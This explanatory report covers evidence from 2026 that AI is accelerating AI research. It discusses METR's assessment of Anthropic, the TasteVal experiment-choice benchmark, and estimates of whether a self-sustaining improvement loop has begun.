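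They mention several things that could slow progress. Developers may run out of good training data, although AI systems might produce their own by acting in simulations and in the real world. Investment may not keep growing 2.5-fold a year. More advanced systems may need much more compute to run, which would leave fewer copies to do research. Each further gain in ability may take exponentially more effective compute, in which case even very rapid growth in compute would bring only steady progress. Laws and regulations could also slow progress.

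A shortage of money or chips slows scaling directly, but slows a loop in software only as far as researchers need experiments. Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know when these frictions will take hold, because the automation of AI research has only just begun. They recommend measuring that automation, and several groups did so in 2026.

### What AI has done for researchers at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

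METR (2026) examined in July what an eightfold increase in code could mean. If extra code is of little use until researchers have also done their other work, they will spend less time coding as coding gets faster. AI must then have sped up coding at least 23-fold to produce eight times the code, yet it would have made the researchers only 2.75 times as productive overall. If code can replace most other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding and need to write only 4.2 times as much per hour to produce the same increase. An eightfold increase is therefore consistent with very different estimates of how much AI helps.

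METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides stronger evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study, took no payment, held about fifteen interviews, and examined Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

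The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

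Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions, but it reports that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Ajeya Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the study. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by far more than two. The reasoning has three steps:

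1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each had supplied half of it and compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three.
2. Software progress itself needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ = 1, labour has to rise by the square of the gain, or four to nine times.
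3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months researchers need a larger speed-up just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough figure is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that they get about twelve times as much done. The agreement is encouraging, but people judge their own productivity poorly, and the second step assumes a value for σ, which Whitfill and Wu could not estimate precisely. If σ were 0.5, as in the example where output can at most double, no amount of labour could have tripled software progress on fixed compute.

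However, compute for research may have grown faster than its earlier trend. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, tripling software progress requires a 7.4-fold rise in labour if compute for experiments is fixed, but only a threefold rise in each if both grow equally. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments, which is a separate input.

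If AI speeds up research mainly by making it worthwhile to buy more chips, the feedback loop is slowed by the time it takes to build chip factories and power stations. Only the part of the loop that works on existing chips could get much faster within weeks.

### Whether AI chooses good experiments

AI could ease the compute bottleneck by wasting less compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing text to train a language model on. The model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, but wrote no code. The same separate AI agent carried out the experiments every time, so programming skill could not affect the comparison much. Each attempt had 40 hours of compute on one H100.

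Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as their standard. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach that score and a model needed 20, the model had a compute multiplier of 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

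The models' final scores doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration, even though the models became much faster at reaching a good result. Both results can be true because scores in such work tend to rise quickly at first and slowly later, so a model that is only slightly better than the expert may reach the expert's final score many hours sooner.

They also produced little that was new. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the submitted solutions by originality. Some only tuned a known method, and others combined or modified published ones. None contained an important part that wasn't already in the literature. The same was true of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. But the human experts, who had the same 40 hours, invented nothing either, so the test can't show that people are better at inventing new methods.

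The problems were also tidier than real research, because each came with a quick, reliable score and nobody had to choose which problem was worth working on. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four of the problems, the models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though this could be chance with so few problems. The models rarely repeated an experiment to check that a small gain was real, while the best human experts measured random variation at the start.

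Epoch AI tested invention more directly, and reported in October 2026 that AI models had failed to match a training method that people had recently developed. This fits the TasteVal results. Today's systems are good at improving existing methods, and most algorithmic progress may consist of such improvements. There is much less evidence that they would find the next transformer, let alone the method that Byrnes thinks everyone has missed.

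### A jump or a steeper slope

The measurements show faster progress. METR estimates that Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. This progress came through a series of models. Even if it had all come in a single step, AI Impacts would count a discontinuity of about one year, far below its ten-year threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that capability had jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and with those included, the scores show faster growth rather than a single jump. The acceleration still surprised people who follow AI closely. Greenblatt, for instance, had expected research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Google DeepMind's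 internal index, described earlier, had kept to a steady rate, so the change may not extend to every leading company.

A steeper slope does not prove that the loop now sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean progress that would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They calculate that this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain per point at about 9%, based on engineers' reports. At a rate of 14 index points a year, a 9% gain per point would make research about 3.3 times as productive each year, but the loop would need it to become seven times as productive. They published this in September 2026, before METR's assessment, and thought the 9% figure was rising.

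Jaffe and Sherburn calculate from the TasteVal results that better choice of experiments would push the loop past the threshold for most of the plausible range, but only in a laboratory where AI directs all the research. If people still received a third of the research budget, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions. When they put their trend into a well-known forecasting model, the estimated chance that better research judgement alone would set off an accelerating loop rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue and that AI will get better at choosing problems as fast as it does at choosing experiments.

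METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration, and Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Both deserve attention, but twelve months of data from one company aren't enough to distinguish a loop with λ/β of 1.2 from one with 0.8, which would eventually fizzle. The two differ by less than a month over the first doubling and the start of the second.

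If the pace did keep doubling each year, the next three years would bring 4, 8 and 16 years of progress at the old rate. In the third year, a company that released a new model every two months would add more than two and a half years of progress at the old rate with each one.
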